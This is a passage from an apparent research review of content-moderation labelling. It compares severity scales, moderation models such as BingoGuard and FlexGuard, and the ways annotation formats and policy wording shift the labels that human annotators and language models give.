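For invasion of privacy, level 1 covers responses that discuss the subject, level 2 covers general instructions and level 3 covers detailed instructions. Level 4 covers instructions that someone could act on directly and that would harm many people instead of one. An annotator can more easily check whether a text contains instructions than judge how bad it is.

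Six annotators labelled 200 responses on this scale, with at least three annotators per response. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises near misses less, was 0.67, so many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels. Yin and colleagues consider this level of agreement comparable to what other teams have reported for binary safety labels, which is encouraging because the scale has more possible answers.

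The team used the scale to build a training set of 54,897 examples and a test set of 988 responses. Its BingoGuard model returns a safe-or-unsafe label and a severity level. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses that each of several models flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
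| WildGuard-7B | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

An overall detection rate would not show where the misses are. BingoGuard's main advantage is at level 2, and all four models miss most level 1 responses. But many of the level 1 misses reflect differences in policy. BingoGuard's safe-or-unsafe training data excludes level 1 responses because including them hurt its scores on other benchmarks, whose policies may treat such responses as safe.

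Yin and colleagues' experiment doesn't support the claim in their abstract that training with severity levels "significantly enhances detection performance". Adding the severity task changed the model's average F1 on public response benchmarks from 84.5 to 84.1 and its detection rate on their test set from 78.9% to 79.2%. A smaller model did very slightly better on both measures without the task. In the body of the paper, the researchers accept that the task had "little to no influence" on binary detection. The experiment was a weak test, since only about 2,600 of the training examples had severity labels. Replacing easy training responses with harmful ones that an earlier version of the model had missed did help, raising F1 by 2.0 points and the detection rate by 3.3. For a binary classifier, the range of severity in the training examples may matter more than severity labels.

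Learning the binary task did improve severity prediction. A model trained only to predict severity had an average F1 of 69.3 across the levels, and one trained on both tasks reached 78.4.

The case for severity labels is stronger when a platform wants to know how bad a response is. LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard both gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 for harmful responses at every severity level. BingoGuard's probabilities also ranked responses to the same question in the wrong order of severity for 80 of 279 questions, even though it had been trained on severity as a separate task. A model's confidence that a response breaks a rule doesn't measure how much harm the response would do, so a platform can't reliably loosen its policy by raising the cut-off on that confidence.

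### FlexBench: the same content under three policies

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether a moderation model can follow a change of threshold. It contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses from existing datasets. Each item has one of five severity tiers, and three "regimes" turn the tiers into binary labels.

| Tier | Share of items | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
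|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Low | 12.5% | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Moderate | 12.5% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| High | 12.5% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Extreme | 12.5% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The researchers adapted each competing model to each regime. For models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", they used 400 extra labelled items to choose a cut-off on the probability of "unsafe". For BingoGuard, they chose a cut-off on its severity levels in the same way. They gave written instructions for each regime to general language models such as GPT-5. The table gives F1 scores for a selection of models, with an added row for a system that flags everything.

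| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| FlexGuard, fixed cut-offs | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
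| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts falls from 83.0 in the strict regime to 67.1 in the loose one. Ding and colleagues report this 16-point drop as 19.2%, relative to the strict score, and take it as a sign that binary models are brittle. But the share of unsafe items also falls, from 50% to 25%, which lowers F1 by itself. A model that always caught 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones would score 82 in the strict regime and 71 in the loose one, even though it was equally good at telling them apart in both. The change in the test's make-up could therefore account for perhaps two-thirds of Qwen3Guard's drop. FlexGuard's score fell only six points under the same change, so its advantage in the loose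 regime is real.

In strict moderation of responses, Qwen3Guard scores 69.2 and WildGuard 66.7, while flagging every response would score 66.7. These models hardly distinguish low-severity responses from benign ones, so adjusting the cut-off does little to improve their scores.

WildGuard's result in the moderate regime is suspicious. Its 54.5 on responses equals the score for flagging everything, yet its reported score with normal settings is 77.5. A search for the best cut-off should have found one that scores at least 77.5. Either the tuning failed or the table has an error, and either way the comparison is unfair to WildGuard.

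### How FlexGuard learns a risk score

FlexGuard names a risk category and gives a score from 0 to 100, and the platform flags anything above its chosen cut-off. Few public datasets record severity, so Ding and colleagues generated the training scores:

1. They took examples with binary labels from two public datasets and had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each one using a written rubric. The rubric gives each tier a band of 20 points and adds points for signs such as clear intent.
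2. They rescaled the scores to match the original labels, squeezing those of safe examples into the range 0 to 40 and those of unsafe examples into 40 to 100. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the example's original label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe.
3. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce the scores along with the reasoning behind them.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each example several times and training favours the attempts that earn the highest reward.

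The reward has two parts. The model gains 1 point for the right category and loses 1 for a wrong one. If r is the target score and r̂ the model's answer, it also receives

2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| ÷ E

where E is the largest error possible for that target. With a target of 70, E is 70. An answer of 50 earns about 0.86 and an answer of 70 earns 2. The model therefore gets partial credit for a near miss, which a reward for the right binary label could not give.

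A platform can set the cut-off from the rubric, at 20, 40 or 60 for the three regimes. If it has some examples labelled under its own policy, it can instead try every cut-off on them and keep the one with the highest F1. Tuning the cut-off this way raised FlexGuard's average from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses. Most of the gain on responses came in the loose regime.

The rescaling in step 2 corrects scores that conflict with the binary label, but it also changes scores that don't. For instance, a safe example with a raw score of 30 drops to 12, which moves it from the low tier to the benign tier. Even so, the judge's agreement with human annotators on 1,000 training examples rose from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for responses.

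The researchers also trained partial versions of the system, which help to show where the improvement comes from.

| Training method | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels only | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random low scores for safe examples, random high scores for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Rubric scores | 67.0 | 75.3 |
| Rubric scores, rescaled | 77.9 | 77.7 |
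| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning for category only | 69.7 | 65.8 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 80.3 |

Turning binary labels into numbers did not improve results on prompts and worsened them on responses. Results improved when the numbers reflected severity. The average of 67.0 for rubric scores must be a mistake, because it is lower than the 73.1 the paper gives for the same model's worst regime. The rescaling therefore probably helped less on prompts than the table suggests.

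### How far to trust the FlexGuard result

A language model proposed the category and tier of every FlexBench item, and people corrected its proposals. A different annotator checked each item in a second round, and a senior annotator settled any differences. This process raised output from about 25 items per annotator per hour to 90, or one every 40 seconds. Ding and colleagues report that the model and the people agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. At face value, people changed about a third of the proposals, so they weren't approving everything. But an annotator who spends 40 seconds on an item may accept a doubtful proposal they would not have made themselves, and the researchers give no figure for agreement between people working without suggestions.

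The two percentages also match, to the decimal, the judge's agreement with people who labelled 1,000 training examples from scratch. Two separate exercises are unlikely to produce identical figures for both prompts and responses. The figures probably come from only one of them, so the rate of correction in FlexBench is uncertain.

A bigger concern is that the proposals for FlexBench and the training scores for FlexGuard came from the same rubric prompts. FlexGuard learned the definitions of severity that the benchmark uses, while Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and BingoGuard learned others. Part of its lead therefore reflects familiarity with the policy. GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8 had the rubric for each regime in their instructions, so they are fairer opponents. FlexGuard's average is 4.5 points above Doubao-1.8's on prompts and 2.9 points above GPT-5's on responses. (The paper gives the lead over GPT-5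 as 9.64%, but its own scores imply 3.7%.)

FlexGuard has little or no advantage on public benchmarks with their original binary labels. It averages 84.0 on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard in loose mode and just behind BingoGuard at 84.4. On responses it has the highest average, 88.3, with Qwen3Guard at 87.6. Training on severity seems to have made the model better at adjusting to a new threshold, but not much better at recognising harm.

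### Separating severity from strictness

All of these projects settle on one severity label per item, by averaging, voting or asking a senior annotator. The Measuring Hate Speech project instead estimates how strict each annotator is and corrects for it. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes labels collected from 11,143 crowd workers for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For each comment, workers answered ten questions about qualities such as insult, dehumanisation and violence, choosing from an ordered set of answers. A statistical model combined the answers into a single score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

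The method comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the harshness of the examiner. For two neighbouring answers to a question, k and k − 1, the model is

ln(pₖ ÷ pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the worker chooses answer k, and θ is the comment's hatefulness. The other three terms make the higher answer less likely: δ is the difficulty of the question (fewer comments qualify as genocidal than as insulting), α is the worker's reluctance to give high ratings, and τₖ is the difficulty of that step.

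Suppose a comment has θ = 1, the question has δ = 0.5, and τ is 0. For a worker with α = −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the odds of choosing the higher answer are about 4.5 to 1. For a worker with α = 1, it is −0.5, and the odds are about 0.6 to 1. Choosing between these two answers, the first worker picks the higher one 82% of the time and the second 38%. They will often disagree, but both sets of answers are consistent with the same θ. A simple average would make the comment look more or less hateful depending on which workers rated it.

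The model can estimate workers' strictness only if their assignments overlap. Each worker therefore labelled 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set, and each new comment went to four workers. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in their theory.

In this model, each annotator has their own threshold, whereas in the threshold model of binary labels they share one and differ only through random error. A low kappa can therefore coexist with accurate measurement, as long as each annotator is consistent. But because each annotator's α is a single number, the model can't represent someone who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another. It also can't detect a bias that all the annotators share.

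Predicting the ten answers first and then combining them improved the classifier only slightly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.843 with the measured scores, compared with 0.839 for a language model trained to predict the final score directly. Treating the answers as ordered worked no better than treating them as unrelated categories. The main advantage is that the labels depend less on who supplied them.

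### What the extra levels cost

Each additional severity level adds a boundary, as a middle label does, and agreement tends to fall. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), the same four annotators labelled 158 song segments and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 on whether a segment was toxic but 0.57 on its severity. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), three annotators rated the tone of texts on four levels. Pairs of them gave identical ratings 85% to 89% of the time, and about 95% once the researchers merged the levels into "accepted" and "rejected". Merging levels can never lower raw agreement, so the rise doesn't mean that the binary labels were more accurate.

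Annotators find some boundaries easier than others, though. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), kappa was 0.50 for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, and averaged 0.67 for the choice between violent and non-violent hate. The figures use different versions of kappa and different posts, but they fit the experience of MaNeCo and BingoGuard that it helps to ask annotators a concrete question (for example, "Does it call for violence?" rather than "How hateful is it?").

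Numbering the levels of a scale also makes the steps between them look equal, and averaging the scores assumes that they are. On the example harassment scale, the step from a passing insult to urging unwanted contact may differ in size from the step from there to a threat. The Rasch approach avoids this assumption by estimating the size of each step from the data, as τ.

Averages cause more trouble in the middle of the scale. Poletto and colleagues list a preference for middle ratings among the known weaknesses of scales, and an average there can hide a split, as it does in SEA-Guard's scores. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a tweet joking about Donald Trump and fake news, which three annotators rated 0 for offensiveness and three rated 2. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "opposition index" to tell such splits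 from agreement on a middle rating:

2 × min(L, H) × (1 − M)

where L, M and H are the shares of annotators who chose low, middle and high ratings. The index is 1 for the joke and 0 for a post that everyone puts in the middle. Another of their examples is a tweet that quotes insults to women in order to condemn them. Three annotators rated it 0 and two rated it 2, giving an index of 0.8. They probably agreed about what the tweet meant and disagreed about whether quoting abuse counts, which is a question for the policy. A severity of 0.8 out of 2 doesn't answer it.

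Language models' ratings also depend on the format of the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models rate the same texts on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. The researchers converted every rating to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal bands. Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different band. Toxicity ratings were the least stable, especially when the scale gained or lost its negative half. This makes sense because toxicity has no opposite for a negative number to represent. A detailed rubric didn't make the ratings more stable. More reasoning did in the models with public weights, but Jo and colleagues still recommend checking results on several scales. A developer who asks for a risk score in a prompt should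 therefore treat the scale as part of the policy and choose a new cut-off whenever the scale changes.

Finally, a platform that can only remove a post or leave it up has to convert the severity score into a yes-or-no decision. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes model judges that rated chatbot responses for harm from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful. For responses from one small model, kappa between two judges was only 0.52, although the shares they called harmful differed by at most eight percentage points. The researchers attribute the disagreement to cases near the cut-off, as the threshold model would predict.

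The cut-off can also matter more than the ratings. In the Italian study, moving the cut-off by one point on a five-level scale changed the share of hateful tweets from 25% to 4%. A platform with one policy and one action may do better to define its cut-off carefully and spend the extra annotation time on cases close to it. Severity levels are more useful to a platform that takes several kinds of action or serves customers with different thresholds.

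## How does asking about several categories together change the labels?

A severity level tells a platform how bad a post is, but a platform that treats threats differently from insults also needs to know the kind of violation. Annotators then have to consider several categories for the same post, and there are three common ways to ask them:

- **One choice:** which category fits the post best?
- **Select all that apply:** tick every category on this list that fits.
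- **Separate questions:** is it an insult, yes or no? Is it a threat, yes or no?

An annotator who can choose only one label for the earlier post about Dana's bakery has to drop either "insult" or "urging contact", though both fit. A checklist and a set of separate questions each allow both labels, but people answer them differently. This is partly because someone who has ticked "insult" on a checklist can stop reading, while someone with separate questions still has to answer the one about contact.

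### Lists and yes-or-no questions in surveys

Survey researchers noticed the problem because telephone interviewers usually ask about each item in turn, while paper and web questionnaires show a list. When Smyth, Dillman and colleagues wrote *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), they knew of only one earlier published experiment, by Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994). On each of its three questions, people marked more options when they had to answer yes or no to every item.

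Smyth and colleagues ran 16 comparisons with students at Washington State University, asking, for example, which student groups they belonged to and which sports they followed. Students marked an average of 4.1 options when they picked from a list and 5.0 when they answered yes or no about each option. The yes-or-no average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15.

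The researchers' explanation is satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. A student with a list can tick the first few options that fit and move on, whereas yes-or-no questions require a decision about each one. Three findings support this:

- Students spent on average two and a half times as long on the yes-or-no questions.
- Students who answered a list quickly favoured options near the top on eight of the ten questions that allowed a test. Slower students did so on only one.
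- Slower students ticked more options on a list than faster ones did (5.6 against 3.7), but speed made little difference with yes-or-no questions (5.2 against 5.0).

The last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because each tick on a list takes time. People to whom more options apply will be slower even if everyone reads with equal care, whereas yes-or-no questions require the same number of clicks from everyone. The preference for the top of the list is better evidence that fast respondents stopped early.

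People may also say yes too readily, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Smyth and colleagues tested for it by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" answer to two of the yes-or-no questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new answer should have reduced the number of yeses, but it didn't.

In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) asked 4,581 American adults about 12 unpleasant events, such as bankruptcy or treatment for addiction, which people have little reason to invent. Some respondents answered yes or no for each event, while others selected the ones that applied from a list. Respondents reported all 12 events more often in the yes-or-no format, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 52% said a mechanic or home repairer had overcharged them, compared with 36% of those given a list. The ranking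 of the events by frequency hardly changed. Lau and Kennedy conclude that the yes-or-no figures are more accurate, assuming that people under-report such events more often than they make them up.

The size of the effect depends on the question. In an earlier experiment that Lau and Kennedy also describe, 78% of people said yes when asked whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44% selected it from a list. They suggest that vague questions about attitudes are more sensitive to format than questions about concrete events.

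Whether a stranger's post is hateful is probably closer to the vague kind of question. Lau and Kennedy's argument also doesn't apply here, because annotators can easily flag a harmless post. The surveys therefore give good reason to expect that separate questions will produce more labels, but they don't show that the extra labels are correct.

Smyth and colleagues point out that a blank box on a select-all list can mean that the option doesn't apply, that the person was undecided, or that they overlooked it. A classifier trained on these labels treats all three as "no".

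### Hate speech and offensive language in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested these formats on content labels. They randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to one of five screen layouts and asked them to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets. All five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets, and each tweet received three annotations per layout.

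| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

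Workers applied each label least often when both categories shared a screen, as expected from the surveys. Order mattered most when workers went through all their tweets twice. Each category received fewer labels when it came in the second round than when it came in the first, perhaps because workers were tired or bored.

When the two questions about a tweet followed each other directly, their order made little difference. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant effect on hate speech (t = 5.93), but the gap is only 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of two sets of about 9,000 labels gives a t of about 2, so the effect is less certain than they report.

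Kern and colleagues offer several explanations for the low rates on the shared screen. Workers may have satisficed, or settled for a good-enough answer, and the hate speech button came first. They may also have shown distinction bias, the tendency to focus on the differences between two options seen side by side. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The screen layout may also have influenced which of two contradictory instructions workers followed. The instructions defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which makes the categories mutually exclusive, but they also gave an example of a tweet that contained both. A worker who ticked "hate speech" on the shared screen therefore had a reason to leave "offensive language" blank. On a separate screen that asked only about offensive language, the same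 worker might well have said yes.

The layouts also produced different labels for individual tweets. Kern and colleagues compared each tweet's majority label across layouts. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the shared screen and the other layouts, and 0.70 to 0.74 among the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have occurred anyway because different people worked on each layout, but the researchers didn't run any layout twice, which would have helped estimate how much.

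### What the classifiers learned

The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, roughly one-seventieth the size of the largest Qwen3Guard model. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but they show how a layout can affect a classifier through the labels alone.

Kern and colleagues tested the classifiers on labels pooled from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a classifier gets right. For offensive language, the shared-screen classifier scored 0.772 and the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the shared-screen classifier scored 0.690, in the middle of a range from 0.681 to 0.704.

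The influence of the layout is clearer in the classifiers' predictions. For offensive language, the shared-screen classifier agreed with the others at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. All the classifiers were trained on the same tweets, so the difference came from the labels.

Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly superior. Their scores measure how well a classifier predicts annotators' labels, and labels can be predictable without being right. Hate speech labels were easiest to predict when they came from the shared screen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separate screens improve training data, although Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) cite it as evidence for this in *Position*.

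### When one answer determines the next question

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that included the one-choice format. The team's conference slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), describe the design. All 1,007 annotators labelled the same 20 tweets. Some chose the category that fit best, while others answered one or two yes-or-no questions, with the second depending on the first. The percentages below come from Kern and colleagues' account of the experiment, and the last column is the remainder.

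| Format | Hateful | Offensive | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators labeled the most tweets as hate speech when they had to consider hate speech first. But the order of the questions also determined which answer ended the questions about a tweet early, which was yes to hate speech in the second row and no to offensive language in the third. Survey respondents sometimes learn to give whichever answer avoids a follow-up question, which is called motivated misreporting. This would explain why the second row has the most hate speech labels and the third has the most tweets with no label, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of order itself.

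Making one question depend on another can also remove valid labels. An annotator might consider a politely worded call to deport an ethnic group hateful but not offensive. In the third format, an annotator who answers no to "offensive" never sees the question about hate speech.

The tweets that an annotator had already seen mattered more than the format did. Annotators labelled the same group of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after worse ones. In a later study summarised in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), annotators also became slightly less likely to flag tweets as the task went on. Neither effect comes from the categories, and shuffling the tweets separately for each annotator keeps these effects from always falling on the same tweets.

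### The same tweets and seven language models

Language models don't get bored or try to save clicks, but they are sensitive to the format too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the 3,000 tweets to seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They kept the definitions the same and varied three features of the task:

- whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language separately, together with hate speech first, or together with offensive language first
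- whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six
- whether it also had to give a confidence score

Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the resulting 12 designs. For the same model, median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between different designs. A developer who checks a model by running it twice with the same design will therefore overestimate how stable its labels are. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

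Much of that range came from the choice of model. Averaged over all designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. The next table gives the effects of the design in percentage points, with the lowest and highest effects for individual models in brackets.

| Change in the design | About the categories? | Effect on "offensive" | Effect on "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
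| Together, offensive language first, instead of separately | Yes | +2.7 (−0.1 to +6.8) | +2.3 (−5.5 to +11.7) |
| Together, hate speech first, instead of separately | Yes | +1.1 (−2.2 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−8.8 to +3.8) |
| Batches of six instead of single tweets | No | −5.9 (−20.0 to +0.3) | +1.8 (−4.2 to +11.0) |
| Asking for a confidence score | No | +2.3 (−0.3 to +4.6) | −1.0 (−12.3 to +2.7) |

The averages combine effects that go in opposite directions for different models. Asking about both categories together, with offensive language first, raised the rate at which Mistral Large 3 labeled text as hate speech by 11.7 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by 5.5. A correction based on one model could therefore make another model's labels worse.

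### Are models more sensitive than people?

Reiter and colleagues compared the models with Kern and colleagues' human annotators and give the results in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The five human rates for offensive language in the earlier table have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.31 percentage points, or 331 basis points.

| | People, five layouts | Models, six designs |
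|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 331 | 463 |
| Hate speech | 270 | 513 |

The comparison excludes the designs that asked for confidence, because none of the human layouts asked for it. On these figures, the models were 1.4 times as sensitive as people for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech.

However, half of the six model designs used batches, and no human layout had an equivalent. Batching had by far the largest effect on offensive labels, mostly because the rate for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell by 20 points. A rough calculation from the paper's estimates for each model suggests that batching alone could account for most of the 463 basis points. If the designs differed only in how they asked about the categories, the models' spread would be about 200 basis points for offensive language and 380 for hate speech. By that measure, the models were less sensitive than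 people to the category format for offensive language and more sensitive for hate speech.

Reiter and colleagues also report that asking about both categories together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 5.98 percentage points but raised the models' rate by 2.67 points. However, the two groups answered in different formats. People checked boxes on a list and could leave a box blank. The models had to write a label for each category, such as "offensive, not hateful", even when they judged both in one response, which is closer to answering two yes-or-no questions on one page. The change in people's labels therefore combines the effect of seeing the categories together with the effect of not having to answer for each one, while the change in the models' labels reflects only the first effect.

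The figure of 267 applies only when offensive language came first, and it averages very different results. The rise was 6.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, but no more than 0.3 for GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. This is weak evidence that models in general react in the opposite way to people. It does support Reiter and colleagues' advice to test the intended model and prompt, because a pilot with human annotators can't predict how a given model will respond. These effects arose with short definitions of two categories, and a prompt containing several complete policies may cause other errors.

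### Why confidence scores didn't reveal the problem

Models are, to some extent, less confident in labels that depend on the design. In pairs of tweets where one label changed between designs and the other stayed the same, the model was less confident about the one that changed in 68% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and the category.

Reiter and colleagues are more negative about confidence than this result warrants. They write that it tracks a model's own repeated answers most closely, but in their figures it tracked agreement with a different design more closely. The average gap between confidence and actual agreement was 5 to 6 percentage points for a different design and 7 to 10 points for repeated runs of the same design. The gap was larger for agreement with people, at 11 to 16 points for the majority label and 16 to 22 for an individual annotator.

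A developer can use the scores to find tweets whose labels might change under a different design, but not to predict how far the overall rate would move, or in which direction. In terms of the threshold model, a low score suggests that a tweet lies near the current line, but not whether a new design would make that line stricter or looser. Average confidence can also be high when many labels are unstable. Mistral Large 3 was on average 84% confident in its hate speech labels, yet 38% of the tweets changed label across the designs.

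Asking for confidence scores raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points, and presenting the same tweets in batches lowered average confidence in those labels by 6.6 points. To measure a format's effect, a developer has to run at least two formats on the same content and compare the results.

### More categories, more overlap

A policy with two categories, such as hate speech and offensive language, has one pair of categories that annotators can confuse, while a policy with 19 has 171. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had people and AI work together to label 265,000 pairs of questions and chatbot answers using 19 categories of harm. Some categories often occurred together, including insults with discrimination and privacy violations with cybercrime.

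The highest reported correlation, 0.55, was between "economic crime" and "white-collar crime". A correlation of 1 would mean the two labels always appear together, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. If each label applied to 5% of the exchanges, a correlation of 0.55 would mean that 57% of the exchanges with one label also had the other.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the real world, and an embezzler who also evades tax commits both kinds of crime. But the written definitions also overlap. White-collar crime includes insider trading, while the examples of economic crime include market manipulation with inside information. "Violence" includes psychological abuse that causes trauma, although "psychological harm" is a separate category.

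Most pairs of categories had low or negative correlations, which Ji and colleagues take as evidence that the scheme distinguishes kinds of harm effectively. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, one category at a time, and that alone would tend to keep the correlations low. Correlations can also be low when annotators confuse two categories. If they can't decide between the two and each picks one, the two labels will rarely appear on the same item.

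The researchers report that making categories finer also makes them less distinct. They noticed this while annotating and didn't compare a finer scheme with a coarser one, so the size of the effect is unknown. For example, dividing "financial crime" into economic and white-collar crime gives annotators a new way to disagree, because fraud by a company's own accountant fits both categories. Merging the two removes that source of disagreement, but the labels then no longer distinguish between them. Finer categories also take more effort. Separate questions about 19 categories require 19 answers for every item, and annotators given a single list of 19 may stop before the end.

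### The right verdict with the wrong category

Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on their data. It correctly judged whether an exchange was safe or unsafe 93% of the time, but it got the full set of categories exactly right only 71.3% of the time. Getting even one of the 19 categories wrong counts as a failure on the second measure. If errors in different categories were independent, 71.3% would correspond to about 98% accuracy on each category.

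The gap between the two figures is still large. If both cover the same exchanges, the model gave the right verdict but got at least one category wrong in about 22% of them. Nearly all of those would be harmful exchanges, which seem to make up about half of the test set. The model would then have got at least one category wrong in nearly half of the harmful exchanges it caught.

The effect of confusing two categories depends on how the labels are used. Suppose 100 posts about Dana break the harassment rule, 60 by insulting her and 40 by urging readers to contact her. A classifier flags all 100 but labels 20 of the 40 calls for contact as insults.

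| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall for violations of any kind | 100% |
| Recall for "urging contact" | 50% |
| Precision for "insult" | 75% |

A platform that deletes every violation will handle all 100 posts correctly. A platform that hides insults behind a warning and deletes calls for contact will leave 20 of those calls available to anyone who clicks through. It will also report 80 insults and 20 calls for contact when the real numbers are 60 and 40, and it will give 20 users the wrong reason for its decision.

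Select-all lists can cause the same error in posts that belong to both categories. An annotator who ticks only "insult" has given the right verdict but left out the label that should have led to deletion. A separate question about contact would make that omission less likely. Separate questions would be less useful for economic and white-collar crime on a platform that blocks both and doesn't report them separately, because confusing the two wouldn't change what the platform does.

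## How much annotator disagreement comes from the policy, and how much from the annotators?

The layout of a labelling screen can change people's labels even when the definitions stay the same. The wording of the question and of the policy can also change how much annotators agree. If everyone works from the same policy, disagreement caused by a gap in the text can look identical in the data to disagreement caused by differences between annotators. To measure the policy's share, researchers have to give different policies to similar groups of annotators and compare the results.

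### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people what they think, as a survey does, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to set their own views aside and apply one written rule. If two annotators disagree about the post on Dana's bakery, the disagreement shows that opinions differ if the project is descriptive, but if it is prescriptive, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule doesn't settle the case.

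A platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets fall between prescriptive and descriptive labeling. One tweet dataset, for example, used 11 detailed criteria, but some depended on opinion, such as whether a hashtag was "problematic".

To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or non-hateful.

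| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond giving one's own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

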